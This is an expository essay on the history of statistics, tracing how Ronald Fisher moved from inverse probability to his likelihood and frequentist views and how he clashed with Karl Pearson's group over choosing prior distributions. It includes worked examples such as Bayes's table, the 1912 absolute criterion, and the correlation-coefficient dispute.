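# Ronald Fisher's Turn from Inverse Probability to Frequentism, and the Problem of Choosing a Prior

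## Inverse probability and why it needs a prior

The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher (1890–1962) learned inverse probability, now called Bayesian inference, as a young man. By 1922 he had rejected it, mainly because it needs a *prior distribution*, and he thought nobody could justify one in most scientific problems. A prior distribution gives probabilities for the possible values of an unknown quantity before anyone has looked at the data. In 1930 Fisher proposed a "fiducial argument", which he believed gave probabilities for unknown quantities without a prior. The American statistician L. J. Savage later described this as trying to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs. Historians still disagree about how Bayesian Fisher was at first, and whether anyone can get such probabilities without a prior is a harder question.

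Ordinary probability theory runs from causes to effects. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, for example, we can calculate the probability of seven heads in ten tosses. Inverse probability runs from effects back to causes, such as from seven heads in ten tosses to the coin's unknown chance of heads. That chance is a *parameter*, a fixed but unknown quantity that describes a population, which here is the endless series of tosses the coin could produce. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan was writing of "inverse" probability by the 1830s, and *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006) explains that the word refers to this backward step from data to parameter.

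### Bayes's theorem

Three quarters of the balls in urn A are white, and half of those in urn B are. Someone picks one of the urns without letting us see which, draws a ball from it, and the ball is white. How probable is it that the ball came from urn A?

Suppose someone chose the urn by tossing a fair coin. Then "urn A and a white ball" has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and "urn B and a white ball" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 2/8. Those are the only two ways to get a white ball, so the probability that the white ball came from urn A is 3/5. Suppose instead that the person picking chooses urn B nine times in ten. The two products become 3/40 and 18/40, and the probability of urn A drops to 1/7. Only the probabilities of each urn before the draw have changed, and without them we can't calculate the probability that the ball came from urn A.

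Bayes's theorem is the general form of this sum. The probability of a cause, given the data, equals its prior probability times the probability of the data if that cause were the true one, divided by the total of the same products over all the possible causes. The divisor is the same for every cause, so the usual short form is

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The *posterior distribution* is the set of probabilities after the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, regarded as a function of the unknown. It is not itself a probability distribution over the unknown: the likelihoods of the two urns are 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to more than one.

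Nobody in the dispute over inverse probability objected to this arithmetic. But Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes’ Theorem*, points out that Fisher and most of his contemporaries used "Bayes' theorem" to mean a whole argument about an unknown proportion, including the assumption of one particular prior. When Fisher attacked "Bayes' theorem", he was attacking that assumption.

The prior in question was the *uniform prior*, which spreads probability evenly over the possible values of the parameter and which people traditionally took to express ignorance. Suppose a gardener plants three seeds from a large batch, and two germinate. Let p be the proportion of the whole batch that would germinate. For any given p, the probability of two successes in three trials is 3p²(1 − p), which is the likelihood. Under a uniform prior, the posterior density is the likelihood scaled so that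 the area under the curve is one. The area under 3p²(1 − p) between 0 and 1 is 1/4, so the posterior density is 12p²(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3 and has its mean at 3/5. The probability that more than half the batch would germinate is 11/16, or about 69%.

That last figure is the sort of result a scientist wants, a direct probability for an unknown quantity, but it depends on the prior. Suppose the gardener has reason to expect poor seed and starts from a prior density of 2(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. The posterior is then proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is symmetrical about 1/2, so the probability that more than half would germinate is exactly 50%. The two priors give different answers here because there are only three seeds, and with three thousand they would give nearly the same one.

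### A ball on a table

Thomas Bayes was an English nonconformist minister. After his death, his friend Richard Price found *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society in 1763. In it, Bayes set out to find the chance that an event's probability lies between any two named values, given only the number of times the event has happened and the number of times it has failed to happen.

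Bayes began his solution by imagining a square table, levelled so that a ball thrown on it is equally likely to stop on any two parts of equal size. Someone throws a first ball, W, and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to one side. They then throw a second ball, O, n times. Each throw is a success if O stops to the left of the line and a failure otherwise. The position of the line fixes the chance of success, p, and since W is equally likely to stop anywhere across the table, p has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A person who is told only the number of successes has to infer where the line is.

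Before any ball is thrown, how probable is each possible count of successes? For a given p, the probability of a successes and b failures in n = a + b throws is

[n! / (a! b!)] × pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ

To average over a uniform p, we integrate this from 0 to 1. The integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ is a! b! / (n + 1)!, so the factorials of a and b cancel, leaving n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1), which does not depend on a. With ten throws, no successes, five successes and ten successes each have probability 1/11.

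Every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely, which can be shown without calculus. The first ball and the n later throws all land by the same process, so when their n + 1 resting places are ordered from left to right, the first ball is equally likely to be in any position. If it is leftmost there are no successes, if it is second there is one, and so on up to n. The result may seem odd because middling counts are the most common when p is fixed near the middle, but here p itself varies.

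The same picture yields the probability that the next throw will succeed. The n + 1 resting places divide the width of the table into n + 2 gaps, and a new ball is equally likely to fall into any of them, whatever the order of the earlier ones. (The gaps differ in size, but nobody who knows only the order can tell which are the wide ones.) If a of the earlier throws landed to the left of W, then a + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of W. The probability of another success is therefore

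(a + 1)/(n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Zabell (2022), in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*, derives both the rule and the 1/(n + 1) result directly from the table. The probability given by the rule is also the mean of the posterior distribution, which for the gardener's three seeds is 3/5, as before. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2. After one success it gives 2/3, and after n successes in a row it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

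The rule only summarizes the posterior, and it is easy to mistake the summary for the whole, as the philosopher Karl Popper did in 1958. He argued that someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of 1/2, and gives it 1/2 again after a million evenly balanced tosses, so the tosses have apparently taught that person nothing. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, answers that the distribution is wide before the tosses and very narrow after them. This difference changes the probability of two heads in a row, which is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 before the tosses, under a uniform prior, and almost exactly 1/4 after them.

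### From Bayes's table to Laplace's principle

The uniform prior for the table follows from how the table was made. Most unknown quantities have no such known mechanism to justify a uniform prior, and Bayes knew this. According to Price's letter, Bayes first thought of simply postulating that the probability of a wholly unknown event is as likely to lie in one interval as in any other of the same length. He then reflected that this postulate "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable". So he proved his result for the table, where nobody could dispute it, and put the extension to other cases in a separate note, the scholium.

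In the scholium, Bayes gives a subtler argument than the one people usually credit him with. He reasons that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect it to happen any one number of times in n trials rather than another. The same is true of the table, where every count has probability 1/(n + 1), so the rule that holds for the table should also hold for the unknown event. Bayes assumes ignorance about the counts, which anyone can observe, and reaches the uniform distribution of p from that assumption. This is still an argument by analogy, and a reader may accept the mathematics without accepting that the rule applies to unknown events.

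In a memoir of 1774, written without knowledge of Bayes's essay, Laplace set out to find the probability of causes from events. He took as his principle that the probabilities of the causes are proportional to the probabilities of the event under each of them. In modern terms, Fienberg notes, this makes the posterior proportional to the likelihood alone, which amounts to a uniform prior. This is the first of the two urn calculations, with the fair coin assumed. Laplace applied the principle to unknown proportions and to the theory of errors, where the unknown is the true value behind a set of imperfect measurements. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, and Todhunter, the Victorian historian of the subject, credited Laplace with giving the general principle its lasting form. A century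 later the principle was in logic textbooks. Jevons wrote in *The Principles of Science* that the ratio of the probabilities of two causes equals the ratio of the probabilities of the event under each.

Aldrich traces Fisher's reading of this history through four decades of his writings. Fisher credited Bayes with cautiously proposing an assumption for one special case, and blamed Laplace for taking it for granted in general. He also supposed that Bayes had held the essay back because he doubted the assumption, but Aldrich finds no evidence for this. Bayes's and Laplace's assumptions do differ, however. Laplace's principle treats every unknown as if a levelled table had produced it. It also faces the problem that a prior which is uniform on one scale of measurement is not uniform on another.

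### Two meanings of probability

Whether a prior must come from a physical random process, such as the throw of a ball onto Bayes's table, depends on what probability means. On one view, probability is a long-run frequency. Saying that a die has a 1/6 chance of showing a four means that about a sixth of the throws in a long series will be fours, which is a claim about the die and how it is thrown. On the other view, probability is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly a person does or should expect something given the evidence.

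For Bayes's table the two views agree, because someone could throw W repeatedly and record where it stops. They disagree when the unknown is, for instance, the distance of a particular star, because there is only one star and one distance. If probability is degree of belief, a prior for the distance makes sense, since a person can be more or less confident that it lies between two limits, though people may argue about which prior to use. It is hard to see what the prior could refer to if probability is frequency, unless the star belongs to a population of stars whose distances astronomers have already surveyed.

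Laplace understood probability in terms of belief. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he treated chance as an expression of our ignorance of the true causes and defined probability by counting "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse probability*, complained that this definition "reduces all probability to a subjective judgment". In the 1920s he had defined probability as the ratio of a part of a population, usually an infinite one, to the whole. Bayes's view is less clear. He defined the probability of an event through the fair price of a prospect that depends on it. Stigler has read this definition as subjective, and Fisher read it as effectively a frequency definition.

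The distinction predates Fisher. Fienberg cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who found at least six writers between 1837 and 1843 separating the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about them, apparently without knowledge of one another. The opposing camps and their names came much later, so it is anachronistic to call anyone in 1912 a Bayesian. Fisher seems to have introduced the word "Bayesian" in notes he wrote in 1950 for a volume of his collected papers, and the opposition of "Bayesian" to "frequentist" became common only in the 1950s.

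### The method's standing around 1910

When Fisher entered Cambridge in 1909, critics had been attacking inverse probability for half a century. The logician George Boole questioned whether its rules applied generally and mocked the uniform prior as an "equal distribution of ignorance", though he kept the theory's traditional foundations. John Venn based probability on frequencies in *The Logic of Chance*, and the Edinburgh mathematician George Chrystal sided with him. According to Fienberg, these critics held that the inverse method did not fit with objective probabilities, and they objected to priors based only on indifference between the possible values.

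Fisher later said that these three had turned opinion against inverse probability. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, went back to their writings and others of the period and concluded instead that inverse methods, at least in modified form, stayed theoretically respectable until the 1920s, when Fisher and then the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman pushed them out of favor for a quarter of a century.

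Statisticians' practice supports Zabell. Francis Edgeworth used uniform priors to derive the curve now called Student's t. W. S. Gosset, the Guinness brewer who published as "Student", reasoned the same way in 1908 when he studied the correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Karl Pearson, the dominant figure in English statistics, accepted Laplace's version but wanted past experience to supply the prior, though the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who later defended inverse probability against Fisher, remarked that Pearson always maintained the principle but seldom used it. No one had a systematic alternative. The Harvard mathematician Julian Coolidge thought Bayes's formula defective but admitted that "we use Bayes' formula with a sigh" because nothing else was available.

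Astronomers and surveyors routinely had to combine several measurements of one quantity. They usually did this by the method of least squares, which Carl Friedrich Gauss had justified in 1809 by inverse probability. Gauss assumed that, before the measurements, all values of the unknown were equally probable. For each possible value, he then considered the probability of getting the measurements actually obtained. By Bayes's theorem, the value that makes this probability greatest is the most probable value of the unknown. If the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, this value also minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and for repeated measurements of a single quantity it is their average.

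Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, examined the textbooks from which an English student would have learned this, by William Chauvenet, T. L. Bennett and David Brunt, and found Gauss's argument without its first step. Each writer calls the probability of the observations P and states, without mentioning a prior, that the most probable values of the unknowns are those that maximize P. The numerical answer is the same as Gauss's, but the reasoning goes from "this value makes the data most probable" to "this value is most probable" with no step in between. Hald (1999), in *On the history of maximum likelihood in relation to inverse probability*, observes that some estimates that earlier writers called "most probable" would today be called "most likely", which implies nothing about the probability of the unknown.

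Brunt's book came out in 1917, but he based it on the lectures of F. J. M. Stratton, the astronomer who was Fisher's tutor at Cambridge. Chauvenet and Bennett are the two textbook writers Fisher mentions in his first paper, published in 1912 while he was an undergraduate. Aldrich thinks that for the next ten years Fisher knew Gauss's work only in this shortened form.

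## Whether Fisher was ever a Bayesian

Fisher's first paper, the six-page *On an absolute criterion for fitting frequency curves* (1912), contains the method he later named maximum likelihood, which estimates a parameter by the value that makes the observed data most probable. But it presents the method in the language of inverse probability. The Cambridge biometrician A. W. F. Edwards, who reprinted the paper with a commentary, called Fisher's attitude in it "paradoxical" in *Three Early Papers on Efficient Parametric Estimation* (1997), because Fisher seems to rest his method on inverse probability and then denies that the result behaves like a probability. The dispute over whether Fisher began as a Bayesian is mostly about how to read a page or so of this paper and some remarks he made about it over the next 25 years.

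A small question about how to estimate the spread of a normal curve seems to have prompted the paper. The estimate is the sum of the squared distances of the observations from their average, divided by either n, the number of observations, or n − 1, as in the textbooks of the time. The question was which divisor to use. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, cites a 1937 letter in which Fisher gave this as his starting point.

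### The absolute criterion

Fisher opened with a more general complaint about how people fitted a curve to observations when they knew its form but not the values of some of its constants. Several methods were in use, and they gave slightly different answers. Fisher thought the closeness of the answers was convenient in practice but harmful in theory, because it hid the fact that nobody had defined the best fit. Aldrich suspects he was criticizing a 1902 article in which Karl Pearson admitted that the definition was "more or less arbitrary" and took comfort from the agreement between methods.

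The method of least squares picks the constants that minimize the total squared gap between the theoretical curve and the observed one. Fisher objected that for a frequency curve, which shows how often each value of a measurement occurs, the result depends on the scale of measurement. If we fit a curve to the sizes of ball bearings, for example, we could record their diameters or their volumes. Switching from diameter to volume stretches some parts of the horizontal axis more than others, which changes the weight each gap gets and therefore the best-fitting constants. With a finite number of observations, we also have to group them before there is a curve to compare, and we choose the positions and widths of the groups.

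In Pearson's method of moments, we choose a curve's unknown constants so that the averages of powers of x are the same for the curve as for the data. With two constants we match the averages of x and x², with three we also match the average of x³, and so on. Fisher accepted that his objections to least squares did not apply here, but he saw no theoretical reason for using these particular equations.

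"But we may solve the real problem directly," he wrote. Let f be the height of the theoretical curve at an observed value x. The chance that an observation falls in a small interval of width δx around x is f times δx. To get the chance of the whole set of observations, we multiply these chances together. The widths do not depend on the unknown constants, so we can drop them, and the chance of the data is proportional to P, the product of the heights. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum:

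log P = Σ log f

Up to this point P has measured the probability of the data, given the constants, which Fisher called θ's. He then wrote that "the probability of any particular set of θ's is proportional to P", so the most probable set is the one that maximizes P. This turns a statement about the data into a statement about the constants, and he gave no reason for it. The textbooks he had learned from did the same. Aldrich describes the absolute criterion as the astronomers' method applied to every problem of estimation. Fisher probably called it "absolute" because the answer does not change when someone rescales the data or the constants.

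### Bennett's integration

Fisher tried his criterion on the normal curve, which he wrote as

f = (h/√π) exp[−h²(x − m)²]

Here m is the mean and h measures precision, so a larger h gives a narrower curve. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1/(2h²). Take three measurements, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 6, and their squared distances from it add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Leaving out a constant, the criterion is

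log P = 3 log h − 3h²(m − 6)² − 8h²

The middle term is zero at m = 6 and negative everywhere else, so 6 is the best value of m whatever h is. That leaves 3 log h − 8h², whose slope, 3/h − 16h, is zero when h² = 3/16. The variance is then 8/3, the sum of squares divided by n.

T. L. Bennett had reached the divisor n − 1 in a lecture on errors of observation that the Survey Department of Egypt printed. He wanted only the best value of h, so for each h he added up P over all possible values of m, then chose the h with the largest total. In our example, the area under exp[−3h²(m − 6)²] is proportional to 1/h. Multiplying by this turns h³ exp(−8h²) into h² exp(−8h²), which is greatest at h² = 1/8. The variance is then 8/2, or 4.

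We can picture P as the height of a hill above a map, with m running west to east and h south to north. Fisher chose the summit. Bennett cut the hill into west-to-east slices, one for each h, and chose the slice with the largest area. When h is small, the curve is wide and fits the data tolerably for many values of m, so the slice is broad. This breadth adds to the slice's area, which makes Bennett's variance larger than Fisher's.

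Bennett's step, integrating the posterior over an unwanted parameter to remove it, is standard in Bayesian inference today. But Fisher called the integration "illegitimate" and said it had "no definite meaning with respect to inverse probability". Stigler takes this to mean that the integration gives no definite answer, because the answer changes with the scale. If Bennett had integrated over hm, the mean measured in units tied to the spread, each slice would have gained a factor of h, which would have cancelled the 1/h and given 8/3 again. The measurements 4, 6 and 8 give us no reason to use m rather than hm.

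Fisher gave the general argument in the last section of the paper. It is easier to follow with only one unknown, so suppose we know that the mean is 6. P for a variance of 4 is then about 0.90 times P for a variance of 8/3. We get the same ratio if we label the two curves by h instead of by variance, since the label doesn't affect the probability of the data.

Suppose we want the probability that the variance is more than 4. If we plot P against the variance, 84% of the area lies to the right of 4. If we plot P against h, the same curves account for 26% of the area. But the probability that the truth lies in a certain region can't depend on how we label the region. Fisher pointed out that the two answers would always agree only if changing the scale never stretched or shrank any part of it, which is "manifestly" untrue in general. He concluded that P was "a relative probability only", good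 for comparing one point with another but not for finding the probability of a range.

The 84% comes from a uniform prior on the variance and the 26% from a uniform prior on h, though Fisher's paper never mentions prior probabilities. He blamed the integration and did not question the earlier step, which had treated P as a probability of the constants.

He was not entirely consistent about n and n − 1 either. He rejected Chauvenet's argument for n − 1, which assumes that the observed spread equals its average over many samples, because a distribution can have zero frequency at its own average. The rule might then pick the only value of h that could not have produced the data. He thought one should instead find how the spread varies from sample to sample, and then choose the h that makes the observed spread most probable. He did not know that distribution when he wrote the paper. Aldrich recounts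 that when Fisher worked it out, he sent Gosset two pages of mathematics proving that the divisor should be n − 1 after all. So the criterion gives 8/3 if we apply it to the whole sample, and 4 if we apply it only to the spread.

### What Fisher said afterwards

In 1917 Pearson and his colleagues published a "Cooperative Study" that took Fisher to have assumed a uniform prior. Fisher replied in a paper dated October 1920 and published in 1921. He wrote that a reader of the study might imagine he had relied on the "equal distribution of ignorance" and on Bayes's theorem, and added, "I must therefore state that I did neither." He also said he had pointed out in 1912 that his criterion was "absolutely independent of any assumption" about prior probabilities. Aldrich checked the 1912 paper and found no such statement. In retelling the story, Fisher also remembered writing of the "most likely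 value" but not of the "most probable value".

The Royal Society received his next major paper, *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922), in June 1921, about eight months after the date on that denial. In it, he wrote that he must "plead guilty" to having based his original argument on the principle of inverse probability. In mitigation, he noted that he had insisted in 1912 that these probabilities were only relative. One could call one value of a proportion three times as probable as another, but not say that the true value was three times as probable to lie in a small interval around the first as in an equal interval around the second. He now argued that "probability" was the wrong word even for comparing single values, because probability is a ratio of frequencies and "we can know nothing whatever" about the frequencies of parameter values.

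The third statement comes from *Uncertain Inference* (Fisher, 1936), a lecture at Harvard's tercentenary. Fisher recalled that he was taught inverse probability in mathematics as a schoolboy, and that it was some years before he doubted it. He used his own case as an example of how slowly mathematical teaching changes, to explain why the doctrine had survived the attacks of Boole, Venn and Chrystal. Two years later he added that he had developed his own ideas and terms only after the "absolute rejection of the postulate of Inverse Probability".

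The denial of 1921 looks out of place among these remarks. Fisher was angry when he wrote it, and that may be the whole explanation. He had already told Pearson in 1916 that his criterion came from the "Principle of Inverse Probability", so he did not invent the admission of 1922 in hindsight. He may also have meant both statements, and not thought that using inverse probability was the same as using Bayes's theorem. The 1922 paper partly supports this reading. In it, Fisher attacks Bayes's postulate of a uniform prior before turning to inverse probability, which he says rests on "the same species of arbitrary assumption" in a "less obtrusive form".

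### The rival readings

Several writers who knew Fisher's work well have seen the 1912 paper as a rough draft of his later theory of likelihood. Aldrich lists Pearson's son Egon, Fisher's daughter and biographer Joan Fisher Box, and Edwards in a 1974 article. Much in the paper fits this reading. P is mathematically the same quantity as the later likelihood, Fisher said it could not be integrated, and he used no prior. On this view, he already had the concept of likelihood and only lacked a name for it, so in his 1922 plea he was admitting that he had misused the phrase "inverse probability".

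The likelihood reading is hard to reconcile with Fisher's admission that he had based his method on a principle, which is more than choosing the wrong word. In *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* (1997), Edwards withdrew his earlier interpretation because it did not reflect what Fisher had written. The likelihood reading also makes the young Fisher seem clearer than he was. In 1912 he called P a probability of the θ's, and in 1916 he was still defending its derivation from inverse probability.

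Seymour Geisser and Donald MacKenzie thought Fisher was maximizing a posterior distribution under a uniform prior. Denis Conniffe took a similar view and suggested that Fisher was following the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had used Bayes's theorem with a uniform prior in 1911. If we choose a scale and put a uniform prior on it, the posterior is proportional to P, so its peak, or *mode*, is at Fisher's maximum. Even Edwards, in his introduction to the reprint of the 1912 paper, wrote that Fisher was "apparently" relying on an implied uniform prior.

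But changing the scale moves the mode of a posterior without moving Fisher's maximum. Suppose again that we know the mean of the three measurements is 6. A uniform prior on h gives a posterior for h that peaks where the variance is 8/3. If we re-express this posterior in terms of the variance, the peak moves to 4/3, because the change of scale raises some parts of the curve more than others. Fisher's P has its maximum at 8/3 on both scales. A Bayesian could match it only by adopting a new uniform prior whenever the scale changed. For this reason, Fisher called the resemblance to a mode "quite superficial" in 1922. He was then defending a new theory, so the remark is weak evidence of what he had thought ten years earlier, but the last section of the 1912 paper already contains the mathematics behind it. Edwards similarly criticizes Geisser for not mentioning that Fisher had called P only relative.

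Edwards proposed instead that Fisher meant something looser by "inverse probability". One of the phrase's meanings was a rule that the probabilities of two causes are in the same ratio as the probabilities of the observed event under each cause. In a longer version of the essay, published in *Three Contributions to the History of Statistics* (Edwards, Hald and Barnard, 1994), he quotes De Morgan's 1838 statement that "causes are likely or unlikely, just in the same proportion" as the observed events are likely to follow from them. De Morgan did not mention prior probabilities there, and neither did Laplace when he stated his principle in 1774. A student who learned the rule in this form could use it without realizing that he was assuming a prior. Edwards argues that only a distinction of this kind can reconcile Fisher's denial of 1921 with the confession that followed within nine months.

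This explains Fisher's behavior well, but the distinction is less sound than he thought. After one white ball is drawn from urn A or B, the ratio rule makes urn A more probable by 3 to 2. The two probabilities must add up to one, so they are 3/5 and 2/5, the same as if a fair coin had chosen the urn. When there are only a few possible causes, then, anyone who accepts the ratios has accepted equal priors. The restriction to relative probabilities matters only when the parameter varies continuously, because turning ratios into probabilities then requires a scale. By 1922 Fisher had seen the difficulty. He wrote that the rule amounts to assuming that our universe was drawn at random from a population of universes in which each of two hypotheses is true half the time. Aldrich notes that from 1930 Fisher treated the rule and the uniform prior as a single assumption.

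Aldrich would take the 1922 explanation literally. Edwards found it puzzling because he could see no argument in the 1912 paper for Fisher to plead guilty to. Aldrich answers that the argument is the single sentence that makes the probability of the θ's proportional to P. That sentence states the principle of inverse probability as Fisher described it in 1922, and Fisher had named the same source in 1916. A weakness of this reading is that it makes Fisher's usage idiosyncratic. His contemporaries used "inverse probability" in connection with Bayes's theorem, and Aldrich could not find anyone else who had based the criterion on the ratio rule.

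Edwards and Aldrich both think that Fisher relied on a rule for comparing parameter values and did not believe it gave him a probability distribution over them. I trust this reading more than the others because it accounts for the sentence in the 1912 paper, the 1916 remark and both later statements.

Stigler doubts that there is a doctrine to recover. He describes the paper as the work of a very bright undergraduate who cared about one mathematical point, that a criterion should give a definite answer, and who had no considered view of statistical theory. Fisher's change of mind about n − 1 supports this reading. The statistician George Barnard also lent it support when he suggested to Edwards that the remarks on relative probability were an afterthought. Those remarks come mainly in the final section, and Fisher ends by thanking Stratton, his tutor, for criticism that had led to "the present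 form of this note". If Barnard was right, Fisher may have started from the ordinary textbook position and noticed its flaw only while revising. This is a guess about a draft that nobody has seen, but Fisher could easily have used a rule he was taught as a student without having a theory of it.

### What his early commitment amounted to

Zabell (1992) wrote in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that "Fisher began life a Bayesian," citing Fisher's remarks of 1922, 1936 and 1938. Thirty years later, in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*, Zabell acknowledged the debate over the 1912 paper and relied mainly on Fisher's recollection at Harvard that he had once seen no reason to question inverse probability.

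That recollection is good evidence that he had accepted what his teachers told him. We can't tell from it how long "some years" were, or what he did with the theory while he believed it. He still appealed to the principle in 1916 but was calling Bayes's assumption arbitrary by October 1920, so he gave up the principle between those dates. He had already refused to treat P as a distribution in his 1912 paper, so there is no published work in which he accepts inverse probability in full, with a posterior he is willing to integrate.

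Fisher's early commitments were Bayesian only in a fairly modest sense. He accepted the inverse tradition as a legitimate part of mathematics, and he borrowed one step from it, inferring the relative probability of parameter values from the probability of the data. This step is equivalent to assuming a uniform prior whenever it yields probabilities at all, so Pearson's group had some excuse for thinking that Fisher had assumed one. But he did not use priors to represent what an investigator already knew, as many Bayesians now do. He also did not say in 1912 whether he took probability to be a frequency or a degree of belief, so we can't place him in either of the later camps.

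Fisher's arithmetic also stayed the same after the change around 1920. In 1922 he still chose the parameter values that maximize Σ log f, and for the measurements 4, 6 and 8 his method still gave a variance of 8/3. But he no longer called those values the most probable, and he needed a new reason for choosing them.

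## The quarrel with Karl Pearson over priors, 1915–1921

While Fisher was giving up inverse probability, he also fell out with Karl Pearson, the founder and editor of the journal *Biometrika*. Until 1919 Fisher was an unhappy schoolteacher who wrote mostly about eugenics. Stigler counts 97 publications by him from 1912 to 1920, 91 of them in the *Eugenics Review*. The quarrel grew out of one of his few publications on statistics.

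### A "most probable" correlation

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Someone who measures 25 fathers and their sons can calculate the correlation in that sample, r, but wants to know the correlation in the whole population, ρ. To judge how far apart the two may be, we need to know how r is distributed across samples. H. E. Soper had published laborious approximations to this distribution in *Biometrika* in 1913. Fisher, in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples* (1915), found the exact distribution by geometry. He treated the n values of each quantity, measured from their average, as an arrow in n-dimensional space, so that r is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

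At the end of the paper Fisher asked what value of ρ to infer from a single r. He rejected as "altogether fallacious" the idea of adjusting r to offset the difference between its average and ρ, because the average depends on the scale. In samples of four pairs from a population where ρ is 0.6, r averages about 0.53, which would suggest adjusting an observed r upward. But if we use t = r/√(1 − r²), which spreads out the high correlations, the average for the same samples is 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.83 and would suggest adjusting downward.

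So he went back to his criterion of 1912, which he described as "independent of scaling", and looked for the ρ that makes the observed r most probable. For fairly large samples this is roughly

ρ = r / [1 + (1 − r²)/2n]

With r = 0.6 from 25 pairs, the formula gives 0.592. Fisher called the result the "most probable value" of the population's correlation, and on the next page the "most likely value", but he did not mention a prior.

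Fisher had applied the criterion only to the distribution of r. If we apply it to all the measurements, it gives 0.6 itself, as Pearson and L. N. G. Filon had found in 1898. Stigler remarks that if Fisher noticed the conflict, he prudently kept quiet about it.

Gosset saw Fisher's distribution as half of a Bayesian calculation. In 1908 he had only been able to guess at the distribution, and only for the case of no correlation. Aldrich quotes him as reacting to Fisher's result by saying that there still remained "the probability curve giving the probability of the real value" once a sample had given r, by which he meant the posterior distribution.

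### Kirstine Smith and the "Gaussian method"

In May 1916 *Biometrika* published a paper by Kirstine Smith, a Danish doctoral student in Pearson's laboratory, on how to choose the constants of a frequency curve. Smith proposed choosing the constants that make χ² (chi-squared), Pearson's measure of how badly a curve fits, as small as possible. To calculate χ², we sort the observations into groups. For each group, we square the difference between the observed number and the number the curve predicts, then divide by the predicted number. χ² is the sum of the results for all the groups.

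She compared this with what she called the Gaussian method, which was Fisher's criterion under an older name. In a footnote she objected that the quantity it maximizes becomes a probability only when multiplied by the widths of tiny intervals around the observations, and that the result is infinitely small. She thought it more reasonable to maximize a probability of ordinary size, the probability of a fit at least as bad as the one observed.

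Fisher sent Pearson a one-page note in reply. He took 53 observations, grouped them in five different ways, and showed that minimizing χ² would shift the mean of the fitted normal curve by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. He called a criterion that depended on the grouping "exceedingly arbitrary". He wrote that his own criterion came from the principle of inverse probability, and for the normal curve it led to Pearson's method of moments. He was defending one of Pearson's favorite methods, and their relations were still cordial, so he may well have hoped for a friendly answer.

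Pearson replied on 26 June. He wrote that everyone knew χ² varied with the grouping, and that measurements always come in groups because nobody can read an instrument with unlimited accuracy. He asked Fisher to "demonstrate the logic of the Gaussian rule", which Pearson had followed in 1897 but now thought "logically at fault". He would not print the note as it stood, because he would have to follow it with another saying that it missed the point. But he offered to consider "a defence of the Gaussian method".

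Smith's objection is weaker than it looks. Any exact set of measurements has a tiny probability, but when we compare two curves the widths of the intervals cancel, so one curve can still make the data ten times as probable as the other. Pearson's request was harder to meet, because he wanted a reason to prefer the curve that makes the data most probable. Fisher's only answer in 1916 was that, by the principle of inverse probability, this curve was also the most probable. Neither Pearson's letter nor Smith's footnote mentioned prior probabilities.

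### The Cooperative Study

Pearson had encouraged Fisher to continue working on the correlation coefficient, but their correspondence lapsed, and Pearson had his own laboratory study the subject without him. In 1917 Soper, Young, Pearson and two others published the results as a "Cooperative Study". Most of it uses formulas, tables and photographs of models to show how the distribution of r changes with sample size, but one section deals with what value of ρ to infer from r.

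Pearson and his colleagues looked for the value of the population correlation, ρ, with the highest posterior probability. Fisher's equation follows if the prior is the same for every ρ, so they concluded that he had assumed all correlations from −1 to 1 to be equally likely beforehand.

Pearson and his colleagues thought experience contradicted the assumption that all values of a correlation were equally likely beforehand. Most biometricians, they thought, would struggle to name two correlations of −0.95 but could easily name twenty near zero or near 0.5. They had recently tabulated nearly 400 correlations between measurements of the human thigh bone and over 300 for the skull, and neither set was close to evenly distributed. If twenty pairs of brothers gave a correlation far from 0.5, they wrote, they would suspect errors in the measurements or some disturbance in how the pairs were selected.

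Their main example was a sample of 25 parent-child pairs with a correlation of 0.6. A uniform prior gives 0.592 for ρ, the same as Fisher's formula. But in series of a thousand or more observations, the correlation of parent and child had averaged 0.46 and had rarely fallen outside 0.40 to 0.52. So they replaced the uniform prior with a narrow bell-shaped curve centered on 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The "most likely" value of ρ then dropped to 0.462.

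A rough calculation shows why the sample had so little influence. If ρ is 0.46, the correlation in samples of 25 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.16, eight times that of the prior. When we combine two bell-shaped curves, each is weighted by the inverse square of its standard deviation. The prior thus outweighs the sample by about sixty to one, and the answer moves only about a sixtieth of the way from 0.46 to 0.60.

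When past experience is vaguer, the sample has more influence on the estimate. Earlier estimates of the correlation between the length and breadth of the skull had ranged from nearly zero to 0.6, with an average of about 0.30. For a new sample of 25 skulls with a correlation of 0.50, Soper and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 and got an estimate of 0.348, whereas a uniform prior gives 0.492. They noted that the choice of prior matters less as the sample grows.

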